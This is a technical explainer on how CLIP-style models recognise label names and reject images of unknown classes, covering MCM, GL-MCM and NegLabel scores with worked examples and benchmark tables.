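The comparison between 53.4% and 18.7% is less reliable than it looks because the benchmark has about twice as many absent names as present ones, which makes choosing among them harder. The gap narrows when Chen and colleagues correct for this. On a version built for the larger LAION-5B collection, they report higher accuracy for absent names than for present ones. The two groups of classes probably differ in difficulty. This does not affect the result of adjusting the names, which compares the same absent classes before and after the adjustment.

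"Absent" also means only that the name is missing from the captions. Photos of these animals and dishes may well have been in LAION with other captions, like the beetle captioned "look what I found in the garden". The study therefore does not show that the image encoder works on things that were missing from its training images.

New products and titles are an obvious source of names a model hasn't learned. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *TV100*, collected images of around 800 television series released after 2021. A pretrained CLIP could not recognise any of the 100 series in the final dataset, but further training on the images improved its performance drastically. The zero-shot failure is partly by design, because Zhou and colleagues chose the 100 series on which CLIP had scored worst. A recent release date is also not reliable evidence that a model hasn't learned a series. CLIP may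 recognise *The Snoopy Show*, one of the series they left out, because the character Snoopy is decades old.

### OODConceptBench: 37 models on the same concepts

OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so outside researchers cannot count its captions. Luo and colleagues instead test recognition directly with a benchmark called OODConceptBench. They wrote 560 short concept phrases, with eight sets of ten in each of seven categories. They gathered images by web search and used an image generator where real examples were hard to find.

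Removing unusable files left 46,833 images. Filtering with a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, then removed images that were close to ImageNet's 1,000 classes or to a bank of 200 vectors for rarer categories, leaving a full set of 30,752. The hard subset is the 14,285 images whose similarity to their own phrase, measured with the same CLIP model, was below 0.3031.

The 2,000 reference images from the previous section, used to set each model's recognition threshold, came in equal numbers from sets of handwritten digits, pet photos and two collections of small everyday pictures. The thresholds range from about 0.10 for a SigLIP model to 0.58 for a CLIP model trained on little data. Average recognition across the 37 models varied considerably by category.

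| Category | Full set | Hard subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-lagged (concepts affected by change over time) | 42.9% | 30.9% |
| Synthetic or fictional | 84.1% | 68.9% |
| Cultural blind spots | 69.9% | 38.9% |
| Fine-grained or texture | 57.4% | 24.6% |
| Environmental shift | 67.5% | 42.6% |
| Viewpoint or scale | 67.5% | 47.2% |
| Typographic conflict (written words contradict the picture) | 79.0% | 53.5% |

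Individual models recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the full set and between 0.5% and 59.6% of the hard subset. Both of the lowest figures come from the smallest model in DataComp, a series of CLIP models trained on different amounts of data. The next lowest model on the full set recognised 25.1%, and the other 35 recognised between 53.0% and 79.8%.

Luo and colleagues report that newer models are not consistently better. For models released in 2021, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, average recognition was 61.6%, 73.6%, 62.9%, 74.6% and 72.5% on the full set, and 22.8%, 48.4%, 41.1%, 51.4% and 52.4% on the hard subset. The models differ greatly from year to year, which makes these averages hard to compare. Two small DataComp models account for most of the drop in 2023, and without them that year's averages would be 70.0% and 46.2%. The 2024 group has only three models, all from one family, and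 the 2025 group consists of four base-size versions of SigLIP 2.

Within the SigLIP family, however, the newer models did better. Four base-size SigLIP models from 2023 averaged 66.6% on the full set and 44.9% on the hard subset, while the four SigLIP 2 models averaged 72.5% and 52.4%. SigLIP 2 scored higher in all seven categories of the hard subset. A newer model has not necessarily learned more of the user's labels, but the benchmark does not show that progress has stopped.

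The hard subset was selected using one of the models tested, and that model's low score there is almost entirely a result of the selection. Its recognition threshold was 0.2949, and the subset contains only images on which it scored below 0.3031. It could therefore recognise only the images that scored between these two numbers, which made up 15.0% of the subset. Three of the five models in the 2021 group are versions of this model, so the rise from 22.8% to 48.4% between 2021 and 2022 exaggerates the improvement.

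Recognition was lower on the hard subset for all 37 models, and Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the subset is generally difficult. Mislabeled images could also explain the result, because every model should score low on them. The manual review removed broken files but did not check whether each picture showed its assigned concept, so mislabeled images from the web search remained. Filtering out images that resemble common categories would catch some of them, but selecting images with low similarity to their phrases would concentrate the rest in the hard subset.

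The sources of the images fit this explanation. About 61% of the web images in the full set are in the hard subset, compared with 33% of the generated ones. However, web photos may also be harder for legitimate reasons, such as clutter or unusual angles. Manually checking a few hundred images from the hard subset would help settle the question.

An image generator produced slightly more than half of the full set. Text-prompted generators tend to produce pictures that match the prompt, and the generated images were more similar to their phrases than the web images were, by 0.036 on average. That is a big difference when thresholds for the CLIP models are around 0.30, and it probably inflates recognition. Wrong labels have the opposite effect. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models and categories than for estimating what share of real-world concepts a model has learned.

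The benchmark also shows that a normal rejection test can miss unlearned names. With pet breeds as the known classes, AUROC was 83.0% with unknown images from the full set and 83.1% with those from the hard subset. The test compares every image with the pet names only, so it cannot measure whether the model learned any other names.

### A procedure for checking a label list

The checks below go from cheap to expensive. For a list of a few dozen labels, most of the work is collecting photos.

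The first step is to write a one-line definition of each label, to settle which captions and photos count as examples of it. For the dog breed samoyed, Parashar and colleagues had to choose a definition that excluded the Samoyed people of Siberia.

**2. Searching public captions for the names.** The text of LAION-400M takes up about 60 GB, while the whole dataset takes up roughly 10 TB, and Parashar and colleagues could search all of its captions in an hour. Searches should ignore case because the text encoder converts everything to lower case. Many matches for a word like "crane" will use the wrong meaning, so the user should also read a sample of the matching captions or have a language model compare them with the definition.

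Public captions are only a stand-in for a model's private training data, but a reasonable one. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four public collections were correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.97. It also helps to look at some of the images whose captions match, because the same study found that between 5% and 36% of the pairs in five collections had no detected concept in common between image and caption.

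No study gives a number of matches in the pretraining data above which one can assume the model learned a label. A practical approach is to test more closely every name with no matches and the rarest fifth of the list.

**3. Synonyms.** A language model can suggest other names for a class, and the caption search shows which is most common. For example, "ATM" is about ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine". When Parashar and colleagues replaced class names with their most frequent synonyms, average accuracy on eight datasets rose from 62.6% to 66.0%. The gain was 8.6 points for flowers but only 0.7 for ImageNet and 0.1 for food. Accuracy on aircraft types rose from 16.7% to 18.0%, so a more common name does not always fix low accuracy.

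A frequent synonym can be too broad. For "tiger", ChatGPT suggested "big cat", a term that is easy to confuse with the ImageNet class "tabby cat". Parashar and colleagues therefore kept a synonym only if its text vector was closer to the vector of its own class name than to that of any other class name on the list.

**4. Testing a few photos of each label.** *AnchorScore* (2026) scores each class by the share of its validation images that CLIP labels correctly. Ten photos per label will reveal a name that fails nearly every time, but they give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the model gets eight out of ten right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 50% to 94%.

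Accuracy alone can be misleading when there are few labels. "Velmo" might be the top match for every scooter photo only because the other labels are "dog" and "cat", while its similarity is too low to pass the rejection rule. The user should therefore also record the similarities and compare them with those of labels that work well. If "dog" photos usually score around 0.30 for their own label and Velmo photos around 0.20, one cut-off will not suit both.

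**5. Counting the winning labels on photos of unlisted classes can reveal a problem label.** A label that wins far more often than the others on unrelated photos is probably attracting unknown images. In the example above, the red plush toy would reveal the problem with "Velmo". The photos should resemble those the system will receive in use.

6. When a label fails, the user can test whether the name or the image encoder is at fault. The user averages the image vectors of about five photos of that class, uses the average in place of the text vector, and classifies the remaining photos. This is a crude version of the test by Chen and colleagues.

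| Text vector works | Average of photos works | Likely problem | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | The model did not learn the name | A synonym, a description in common words, or example images |
| No | No | The image encoder does not separate the class | A broader label or a different model |
| Yes | No | The five photos are too few or too unusual | Keep the name and collect more photos |

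The user needs to repeat steps 3 to 6 after switching models, because a name that works in one model may fail in another. The user also needs to retest the old labels after adding new ones, because an image that matched an old label may match a new one better.

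## Scoring an image against the known labels alone

Once the label names work, the user needs a score that separates images of known classes from images of unknown ones. The simplest scores use only the similarities between the image and the listed names, so they need no extra words and no training. Ming and colleagues introduced Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), the score of this kind that later papers most often use as a baseline.

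### Computing MCM

MCM is the largest softmax share that any listed label receives:

MCM = exp(s_top / τ) / [exp(s_1 / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ)],

where s_1 to s_K are the image's similarities to the K labels, s_top is the largest of them, and τ is the temperature. Ming and colleagues set τ to 1 by default, a hundred times higher than the value CLIP learned in pretraining. The procedure is ordinary zero-shot classification with one extra step. If MCM reaches the threshold, the answer is the most similar label, and otherwise the rule rejects the image.

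The invented dog photo had similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to dog, cat and car. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 1.350, 1.221 and 1.197, which add up to 3.768, so MCM is 1.350 / 3.768 = 0.358. The wolf photo had similarities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.17 to the same labels, so its MCM is 1.284 / 3.691 = 0.348. A threshold of 0.353 accepts the dog and rejects the wolf.

Both scores look low because MCM can't fall below 1/K, which is 0.333 for three labels. Only the small excess over that minimum is informative.

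Softmax ignores a drop that lowers all the similarities equally, so a dim dog photo with 0.24, 0.14 and 0.12 still scores 0.358.

### What the temperature changes

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) notes that temperature changes a model's confidence but not its predictions. But rejection depends on how different images rank by confidence, and that ranking can change with the temperature. The table adds a hypothetical photo of a dog and a cat together, which is a known image because both labels are on the list.

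| Photo | dog | cat | car | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.358 | 0.99995 |
| Dog and cat | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.352 | 0.731 |
| Wolf | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.348 | 0.993 |

At temperature 1, both known photos score above the wolf. At 0.01, the wolf scores far above the photo of the dog and cat, so no threshold accepts both known photos and rejects the wolf. A low temperature makes the score depend almost entirely on how far the top label is ahead of the second, and "cat" is a close second in the photo of the dog and cat.

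At a high temperature, what counts is the winner's lead over the average label. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, give the approximation

MCM ≈ 1/K + (s_top − s_mean) / (Kτ),

which holds when τ is much larger than the spread of the similarities. For the dog photo it gives 0.3578, against an exact value of 0.3582. On their main benchmarks, replacing MCM with the simple difference s_top − s_mean changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points. This also explains why Ming and colleagues found similar performance at any temperature from 0.5 to 100. Raising the temperature beyond that point shrinks the scores but barely reorders the images.

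The temperature matters in practice because classification code usually applies CLIP's own value of 0.01, so taking the largest probability from it gives the low-temperature score. In *GL-MCM*, an extension of MCM described below, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 raised FPR95 from 35.3% to 50.7% on ImageNet, and from 31.1% to 43.9% on a set of photos with several objects.

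### The theorem about softmax

Ming and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to use softmax with CLIP. CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so known and unknown images often have nearly the same top similarity. Softmax makes the top label's lead over the other labels clearer. In a supervised classifier, the correct label already scores much higher than the others, so softmax can make the classifier overconfident.

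The theorem compares two rules, each with a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. One rule uses the highest raw similarity, with threshold λ_raw, and the other uses MCM, with threshold λ. The theorem assumes that an unknown image is about equally similar to all the labels. Formally, take every label except the top one and average how far each falls below the runner-up. This average must be less than some constant δ for every unknown image. Then, for any temperature above

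T = λ(K − 1)(λ_raw + δ − s_second) / (Kλ − 1),

where s_second is the runner-up's similarity, MCM accepts no more unknown images than the raw similarity does.

The proof begins with an unknown image that MCM accepts. Since exp(x) is at least 1 + x, the top label's leads over the other labels must add up to more than (K − 1/λ)τ. By assumption, the other labels are close to the runner-up, so the top label must also lead the runner-up by some minimum amount. If τ exceeds T, that lead puts the top similarity above λ_raw, so the raw rule would have accepted the image too.

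To check the condition, Ming and colleagues treated 100 ImageNet classes as known and plant photos from iNaturalist as unknown. They estimated λ_raw at 0.26, δ at 0.03, s_second at 0.23 and λ at 0.011. These values give T ≈ 0.65, so their temperature of 1 meets the condition. They read the values off histograms, so the margin is uncertain. If λ were 0.0106 instead of 0.011, T would be about 1.05 and the condition would fail.

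Raising the temperature doesn't fix this, because λ must then be reset closer to 1/K. At a temperature of 10, λ would be about 0.0101 and T about 6, which leaves roughly the same relative margin. Whether the condition holds depends mostly on the images.

The assumption that an unknown image is about equally similar to every known label is plausible for far unknowns. A photo of a fern has little to do with any label on a list of vehicles, and Ming and colleagues note that vectors spread evenly over a space with hundreds of dimensions tend to be about equally far from one another.

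It is much weaker for a wolf. Suppose the list has 100 labels, and the wolf photo scores 0.28 for "husky", 0.27 for "malamute" and 0.17 on average for the other 98. The labels other than "husky" then score about 0.10 below "malamute" on average, so δ must be at least that large for the whole test. With the other estimates unchanged, T rises to about 1.4, and the theorem no longer covers a temperature of 1.

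On the short list of dog, cat and car, the formal assumption holds for the wolf because "cat" and "car" have similar scores. But the assumption doesn't limit how well the top label fits, and "dog" can fit a wolf very well. The theorem also guarantees only that MCM does no worse than raw similarity, and both rules may accept the wolf.

### Comparing softmax with cosine, entropy and sigmoid

Common alternatives to the largest softmax share are the highest raw cosine similarity, SigLIP's sigmoid score and entropy. Entropy measures how evenly softmax spreads the shares over the labels, so a low value suggests the image belongs to a known class.

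| Score | Dog photo | Wolf photo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest softmax share, τ = 1 | 0.358 | 0.348 |
| Raw cosine | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Entropy, τ = 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Sigmoid, scale 100 and bias −27 | 95% | 12% |

The sigmoid score ranks images exactly as raw cosine does, although it looks the most decisive. If a user instead applies softmax to SigLIP's logits, the bias cancels out because it adds the same amount to every label, leaving an ordinary softmax share at a low temperature.

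In their two-pass test on ImageNet, Miller and colleagues compared the scores on six models. The table shows AUROC.

| Model | Softmax | Entropy | Raw cosine or sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 80.2% | 72.2% |
| ALIGN | 81.0% | 80.9% | 72.4% |
| CoCa | 79.0% | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| ImageBind | 82.8% | 84.3% | 79.2% |
| LanguageBind | 83.9% | 85.4% | 81.6% |
| SigLIP | – | – | 81.0% |

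Raw cosine did worst on all five models where the scores can be compared, and entropy slightly beat softmax on four of them. Miller and colleagues conclude that similarity relative to the other labels is a better guide than similarity alone. SigLIP's result is good for a raw score, but LanguageBind's raw cosine did about as well, so the table doesn't show that training with a sigmoid makes raw similarities more useful for rejection.

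In Ming and colleagues' ImageNet tests, entropy accepted 92.4% of unknown images at the 95% threshold, against 42.7% for MCM. The temperature probably explains much of the conflict. At temperature 1, the shares are almost equal for every image, so entropy mostly reflects how much the similarities vary across the whole list. At CLIP's own temperature, it reflects competition among the few best labels. Anyone who uses entropy should therefore test several temperatures.

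*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) also found that CLIP detected unknown classes very well with raw cosine, but its detection was mediocre with softmax. Softmax was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones among images of known classes. CLIP's advantage over other models shrank greatly as the unknown classes became harder to detect.

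De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detection scores on 17 sets of known images. Their FPR95 figures for CLIP show that the better score depends on the set of known classes, which makes the disagreement less surprising.

| Known images | MCM | Raw cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 60.0% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 32.2% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small everyday pictures) | 19.4% | 14.5% |
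| CIFAR-100 (the same, with more classes) | 82.4% | 61.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 30.8% | 23.5% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 23% | 2% |

One explanation for the pattern distinguishes how strongly an image fits its best label from how far that label stands out from the others. Raw cosine measures the first and MCM the second. On a list of 200 bird species, a bird photo fits many labels fairly well, so no label stands out much, but its best similarity is far higher than that of a photo without a bird. With ImageNet's varied classes, a known photo usually fits one label clearly better than the rest. Satellite images and line drawings don't clearly match any of their own labels, and MCM performs close to chance on them.

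Each of the seven scores accepted more than 80% of unknown images on at least one set. Replacing CLIP with another model changed which score was best in 7 of 13 comparisons, so a ranking from one benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a score elsewhere.

De la Jara and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence with the original score. Their method converts each of the three into a percentile among known images and keeps the lowest. A photo whose percentiles are 70, 60 and 3 gets a 3, so one low percentile is enough to reject it. With MCM as the original score, average FPR95 fell from 42.6% to 30.5%. The method needs unlabelled photos of the known classes, 1,000 in their main tests, so it no longer works from names alone. They also developed it on smaller versions of the tasks behind that average, so the improvement may be overstated.

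### MCM's results in 2022 and since

Ming and colleagues tested MCM using photos of plants, scenes and textures from four datasets as the unknown images. The table gives average FPR95 for a base-size CLIP model. They did not report raw cosine results for two of the datasets.

| Known classes | MCM | Raw cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Cars | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33% | 2.22% |
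| Oxford pets | 1.70% | 0.14% |
| Food-101 | 1.86% | 2.37% |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60% | 13.93% |
| CUB-200 birds | 7.09% | – |
| ImageNet-100 | 32.58% | – |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 42.74% | 69.08% |

The best figures come from easy tests, such as rejecting a photo of a plant when the known labels are car types. Raw cosine similarity did just as well on that test. On the full ImageNet label list, a larger CLIP model reached an average AUROC of 91.49% and an FPR95 of 38.17%. Averaging five prompt templates lowered the FPR95 to 35.23%.

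That AUROC was higher than those of several classifiers trained on ImageNet, even though MCM used only class names. A classifier trained on the same CLIP model's image vectors did better, reaching 93.50% when scored by energy, a measure that combines the scores of all the classes. Textures were the hardest unknowns for MCM, and the larger model still accepted 59.88% of them. These images share no classes with ImageNet, so unknowns far in meaning from the known classes are not always easy to reject.

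The test with similar classes used ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, whose classes include a Swiss mountain dog and a timber wolf. FPR95 was 5.00% when the ten classes were known and the twenty unknown, and 12.91% when the roles were reversed. A method that compared only image vectors had an FPR95 of 78.32% and 43.03%, respectively.

These averages are little guide to how well wolves are rejected, because the twenty unknown classes also include a balloon, a starfish and a space shuttle, which hardly resemble any of the ten known classes. If the unknown classes have equal numbers of images, accepting every timber wolf and rejecting everything else would also produce an FPR95 of 5%. A user who cares about a particular unknown class that resembles a known one needs to measure the error on that class separately.

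Newer zero-shot methods have improved on MCM. All the figures below use the same ImageNet benchmark and the base-size CLIP model.

| Method | What it adds to CLIP | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCM | Nothing | 42.74% | 90.77% |
| GL-MCM | Scores for local image regions | 35.25% | 91.51% |
| GL-MCM with SAN | A trained component for locating objects | 32.91% | 92.10% |
| CLIPN | A second text encoder trained to express "no" | 31.10% | 93.10% |

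Of these, only MCM and GL-MCM work from the known labels and an unmodified CLIP model. According to *COOkeD* (2025), a method called TAG instead applies older detection scores to CLIP's vectors. *COOkeD* combines an MCM-style score with classifiers trained on the known images, so it is no longer zero-shot.

De la Jara and colleagues avoided this benchmark because its unknown photos overlap with ImageNet, including one verified duplicate. On OpenOOD v1.5, which addresses these problems and separates near from far unknowns, MCM had an FPR95 of 60.0%. LogitGap, a 2025 score that also uses only the known labels, had 59.1%, and GL-MCM had 53.1%. A method that adds outside words as negative labels had 41.5%.

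### What happens as the label list grows

MCM's lowest possible value falls as labels are added, and typical scores fall with it. The check of the theorem used a threshold of about 0.011 with 100 labels, while Miyai and colleagues used 0.0178 in a test with 60. A threshold chosen for one list is therefore unsuitable for a list of another length.

Longer label lists can also make known and unknown images harder to separate. Suppose the user adds "husky" to dog, cat and car, and the new label has a similarity of 0.25 to the dog photo and 0.27 to the wolf photo.

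| Label list | MCM, dog photo | MCM, wolf photo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog, cat, car | 0.358 | 0.348 |
| dog, cat, car, husky | 0.267 | 0.262 |

The old threshold of 0.353 now rejects both photos. The gap between their scores has halved, from 0.010 to 0.005, partly because every score shrinks and partly because the wolf photo now has a better match among the labels. A threshold of 0.265 still separates these two photos, but it leaves less room for variation among dog photos.

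Raw cosine avoids the first problem because adding a label never lowers an image's highest similarity, but the second problem affects it more. De la Jara and colleagues tested both scores on random subsets of ImageNet's classes and found that raw cosine fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. Every new label gives an unknown image another chance at a high similarity, while a known image usually has its best match already.

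MCM also does worse with longer class lists. In the 2022 tests, its FPR95 on the same unknown images rose from 0.33% with ten ImageNet classes to 32.58% with 100 and 42.74% with 1,000. List length may not explain the whole increase, because the ten classes in ImageNet-10 are also clearly distinct. Miller and colleagues tested the effect more directly by keeping ImageNet's images and adding related class names to its list, which made both accuracy and rejection worse.

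### Photos that mix listed and unlisted objects

MCM uses one vector for the whole image, so a small dog in a busy street contributes little to it. Miyai and colleagues designed GL-MCM (Global-Local Maximum Concept Matching) for photos like this, when the user wants to accept any image that contains a listed class.

CLIP's image encoder divides a photo into a grid, 14 by 14 regions in the model they used, and normally pools the regions into one vector. GL-MCM also takes each region's vector before pooling and compares it with the labels. The local score is the largest softmax share that any label receives in any region, and

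GL-MCM = MCM + w × (local score),

where the weight w sets how much the regions count. Miyai and colleagues used 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates, and 1 for photos with several objects.

In an invented example, one street photo shows a small dog beside a bicycle and another shows only the bicycle. The label list is dog, cat and car, and w is 1.

| Photo | Whole-image similarities (dog, cat, car) | MCM | Best region's similarities | Local score | GL-MCM |
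| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog and bicycle | 0.22, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.338 | 0.29, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.358 | 0.696 |
| Bicycle only | 0.18, 0.18, 0.21 | 0.340 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.345 | 0.685 |

MCM ranks the bicycle photo slightly higher because the street scene makes "car" stand out. The region that contains the dog reverses the order.

To test this, Miyai and colleagues built two sets of known images from COCO and Pascal VOC photos, in which every photo showed one listed class and at least one object from an unlisted class. GL-MCM lowered FPR95 from 73.96% to 62.21% on the COCO set and from 38.88% to 31.12% on the VOC set. At thresholds that let through about the same number of unknown images, GL-MCM accepted 3,817 of the 5,000 COCO photos, compared with 3,247 for MCM. The number of accepted photos rose most for traffic lights, which are usually small in a photo, from 279 to 412.

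The COCO result is still poor, because a threshold that keeps 95% of the known photos also accepts three out of five unknown ones. Local scores alone don't work well either. Their FPR95 on ImageNet was 73.59%, much worse than MCM's, because a single region may show too little of a large object. Textures are also still difficult. On the COCO set, GL-MCM accepted 72.08% of them, compared with 65.10% for MCM, although a CLIP model with a different image encoder did better on textures with GL-MCM in the ImageNet test.

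GL-MCM accepts the street photo because of the dog but still gives no information about the bicycle. The local score makes the same mistake on near unknowns as the whole-image score, since a region showing a wolf's head may match "dog" very closely.

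## Adding negative labels to catch unknown images

The wolf photo gets the label "dog" because nothing else on the list of dog, cat and car fits it better. If the list also included "coyote", the photo would probably match that word more closely, and the user could reject the photo because of that match. A word added for this purpose is a negative label. It has to fit unknown images better than known ones, but it doesn't have to name the unknown class correctly. Someone has to choose these words without knowing which unknown images will turn up.

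### From names given by hand to a bank of 10,000 words

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started with the easiest case, in which the tester already knows the names of the unknown classes and can give them to CLIP as extra labels. This gives an idea of how much good names can help, but few users know the names in advance.

ZOC, a 2022 method by Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, gets the names from the image instead. It trains a text generator to propose candidate labels for each photo, so a wolf photo might produce "wolf" and "snow". The user no longer has to guess which unknown objects will appear, but the method depends on how good the generator is. It did badly when the known classes were ImageNet's 1,000, with an FPR95 of 85.2% compared with 43.9% for MCM. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language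 Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures and suggests that the generator may fail to propose useful names when there are so many known classes.

NegLabel uses the same large bank of words for every image. It builds the bank in four steps, using only the text encoder.

1. Collect tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet.
2. Put each candidate word and each known label into a prompt, and compute their text vectors.
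3. For each candidate, compute the cosine similarity to every known label and find the value that only 5% of the known labels exceed.
4. Keep the 10,000 candidates for which this value is lowest.

In the paper's notation, the distance of a candidate word w from the known labels y_1 to y_K is

d(w) = 5th percentile of {−cos(w, y_1), …, −cos(w, y_K)},

and NegLabel keeps the words with the largest d. With 1,000 known labels, d(w) is roughly the distance to the 50th closest one. Jiang and colleagues avoided using the single closest label because a few known labels have unusual vectors that would distort the measurement. They tried other percentiles, and the 5th worked best.

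The table applies the rule to the known labels dog, cat and car. The similarities are invented, and they are higher than image-text similarities because they are between pieces of text. With only three known labels, the 5th percentile is close to the value for the nearest label, so the last column gives the highest similarity.

| Candidate word | dog | cat | car | Closest known label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
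| puppy | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| coyote | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| forest | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| theorem | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If the bank has room for two words, the rule picks "theorem" and "forest". It correctly leaves out "puppy", since a puppy is a dog, but it also leaves out "coyote", the best word here for catching wolves. A bank of three would include "coyote" and still exclude "puppy". Because the rule ranks words by how close they are to "dog", the size of the bank determines how many useful near neighbours and how many synonyms it includes.

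The percentile also lets some synonyms through. "Squeezebox" means almost the same thing as ImageNet's "accordion" class, but with 1,000 labels the rule uses the distance to about the 50th closest label, which is probably not a musical instrument. "Squeezebox" could therefore pass as a negative label even though it describes a known class.

### Computing the score

NegLabel's score is the share of the softmax that goes to the known labels as a group:

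score = N / (N + B),

where N is the sum of exp(s / τ) over the known labels, B is the same sum over the negative labels, and s and τ are the similarity and the temperature as before. Jiang and colleagues set τ to 0.01. The threshold works as it does for MCM.

The table adds "coyote" and "forest" as negative labels for three photos from earlier sections.

| Photo | dog | cat | car | coyote | forest | Score |
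| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.998 |
| Wolf | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Dog and cat | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.998 |

For the wolf, dividing every term by exp(25) simplifies the arithmetic. The known labels contribute 1 + 0.007 + 0.0003 = 1.007. "Coyote" contributes exp(3) = 20.09 and "forest" contributes exp(−1) = 0.37, for a total of 20.45. The score is 1.007 / (1.007 + 20.45) = 0.047. For the dog, the similarity to "coyote" is 0.06 lower than to "dog", so "coyote" contributes exp(−6) = 0.002 and the score stays close to 1.

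The photo of a dog and a cat scored only 0.731 under MCM at this temperature. NegLabel adds the shares of "dog" and "cat", so the split between them does not matter. Jiang and colleagues chose the sum for this reason. CLIP often confuses similar classes, such as huskies and malamutes, and rejecting unknown images does not require deciding which of two known classes is right.

### When a negative label describes a known class

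Suppose the bank also contains "puppy", with a similarity of 0.31 to the dog photo. It contributes exp(1) = 2.72 where "dog" contributes 1, so the dog's score falls from 0.998 to 0.27. This one false negative label could cause the photo to be rejected as unknown. At such a low temperature, a word's similarity only has to be 0.01 higher than the correct label's to have this effect.

Synonyms and narrower terms like "puppy" are the obvious false negatives, but a word can also lower the scores of known images without naming a known class. "Forest" is a sensible negative label for a list of animals and vehicles. But if a photo of a dog in the woods has a similarity of 0.26 to "dog" and 0.27 to "forest", its score is again about 0.27. Removing every synonym of "dog" from the bank would not help.

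Images of known classes are also at risk of rejection if the model never learned the class name. The photo of the fictional Velmo scooter scored 0.24 for "car" and 0.20 for "Velmo". If the bank contains "moped" and the photo scores 0.30 for it, its known-class score is about 0.003. The selection rule would not identify "moped" as a near-synonym of "Velmo", because it compares text vectors and the vector for "Velmo" does not capture the word's meaning. The user should therefore check which known labels the model has learned before adding a large bank of negatives.

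NegLabel limits the harm from false negatives by splitting the 10,000 words into 100 groups of 100, computing a score for each group with all the known labels, and averaging the 100 scores. This helps even with two groups. For example, suppose one group contains "coyote" and "forest" and the other contains "puppy" and "bridge", where "bridge" fits neither photo and "puppy" has a similarity of 0.24 to the wolf photo.

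| Photo | One group of four | Coyote, forest | Puppy, bridge | Average of the two groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.27 | 0.998 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Wolf | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Grouping raises the dog photo's score, but it also raises the wolf photo's, because the group without "coyote" has no good match for a wolf. With 100 groups, any single word can change the final score by at most 0.01, so one matching word, such as "puppy" for the dog or "coyote" for the wolf, is no longer enough to reject an image. NegLabel rejects an image only when words in many different groups fit it better than the known labels do.

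### NegLabel's results on ImageNet

Jiang and colleagues ran the ImageNet test from the previous section, again with the base-size CLIP model.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZOC | 85.19% | 81.79% |
| MCM | 43.93% | 90.82% |
| CLIPN (trained) | 31.10% | 93.10% |
| NegLabel | 25.40% | 94.21% |

NegLabel also beat eight detection methods that used a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet's labelled images. The best of those eight had an FPR95 of 37.93%. NegLabel adds about a millisecond per image, and choosing the words takes a few minutes on one graphics card.

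The improvement over MCM was much larger on known images that look unusual. These images show ImageNet classes in sketches, art, cartoons, and photos that older classifiers get wrong.

| Known images | MCM, FPR95 | NegLabel, FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 70.13% | 27.42% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, toys and so on) | 76.72% | 20.63% |
| ImageNet-A (photos that a standard classifier mislabels) | 80.88% | 43.23% |

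Jiang and colleagues attribute this to NegLabel's sum over the known labels. A sketch of a husky may be hard to tell from a malamute, which lowers its MCM score, but it still matches dog breeds better than it matches 10,000 unrelated words. NegLabel is therefore a good choice for users who want to accept unusual-looking images of known classes.

Unknown classes that resemble the known ones are harder to reject. With ImageNet-20 as the known classes and ImageNet-10 as the unknown ones, NegLabel's FPR95 was 4.60%, against 13.04% for MCM. With 100 known classes and the same ten unknown classes, the figures were 40.20% and 60.00%. NegLabel still accepted about two in five unknown images in the second test, as one would expect when negative labels are selected for being far from the known labels.

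Some of the gain comes from simply adding many words. When Jiang and colleagues picked 10,000 WordNet words at random, FPR95 was 34.69%, already better than MCM. Choosing distant words lowered it to 28.19%, and grouping them lowered it further to 25.40%.

| Negative labels | Chosen by NegLabel, FPR95 | Chosen at random, FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 46.20% | 40.97% |
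| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

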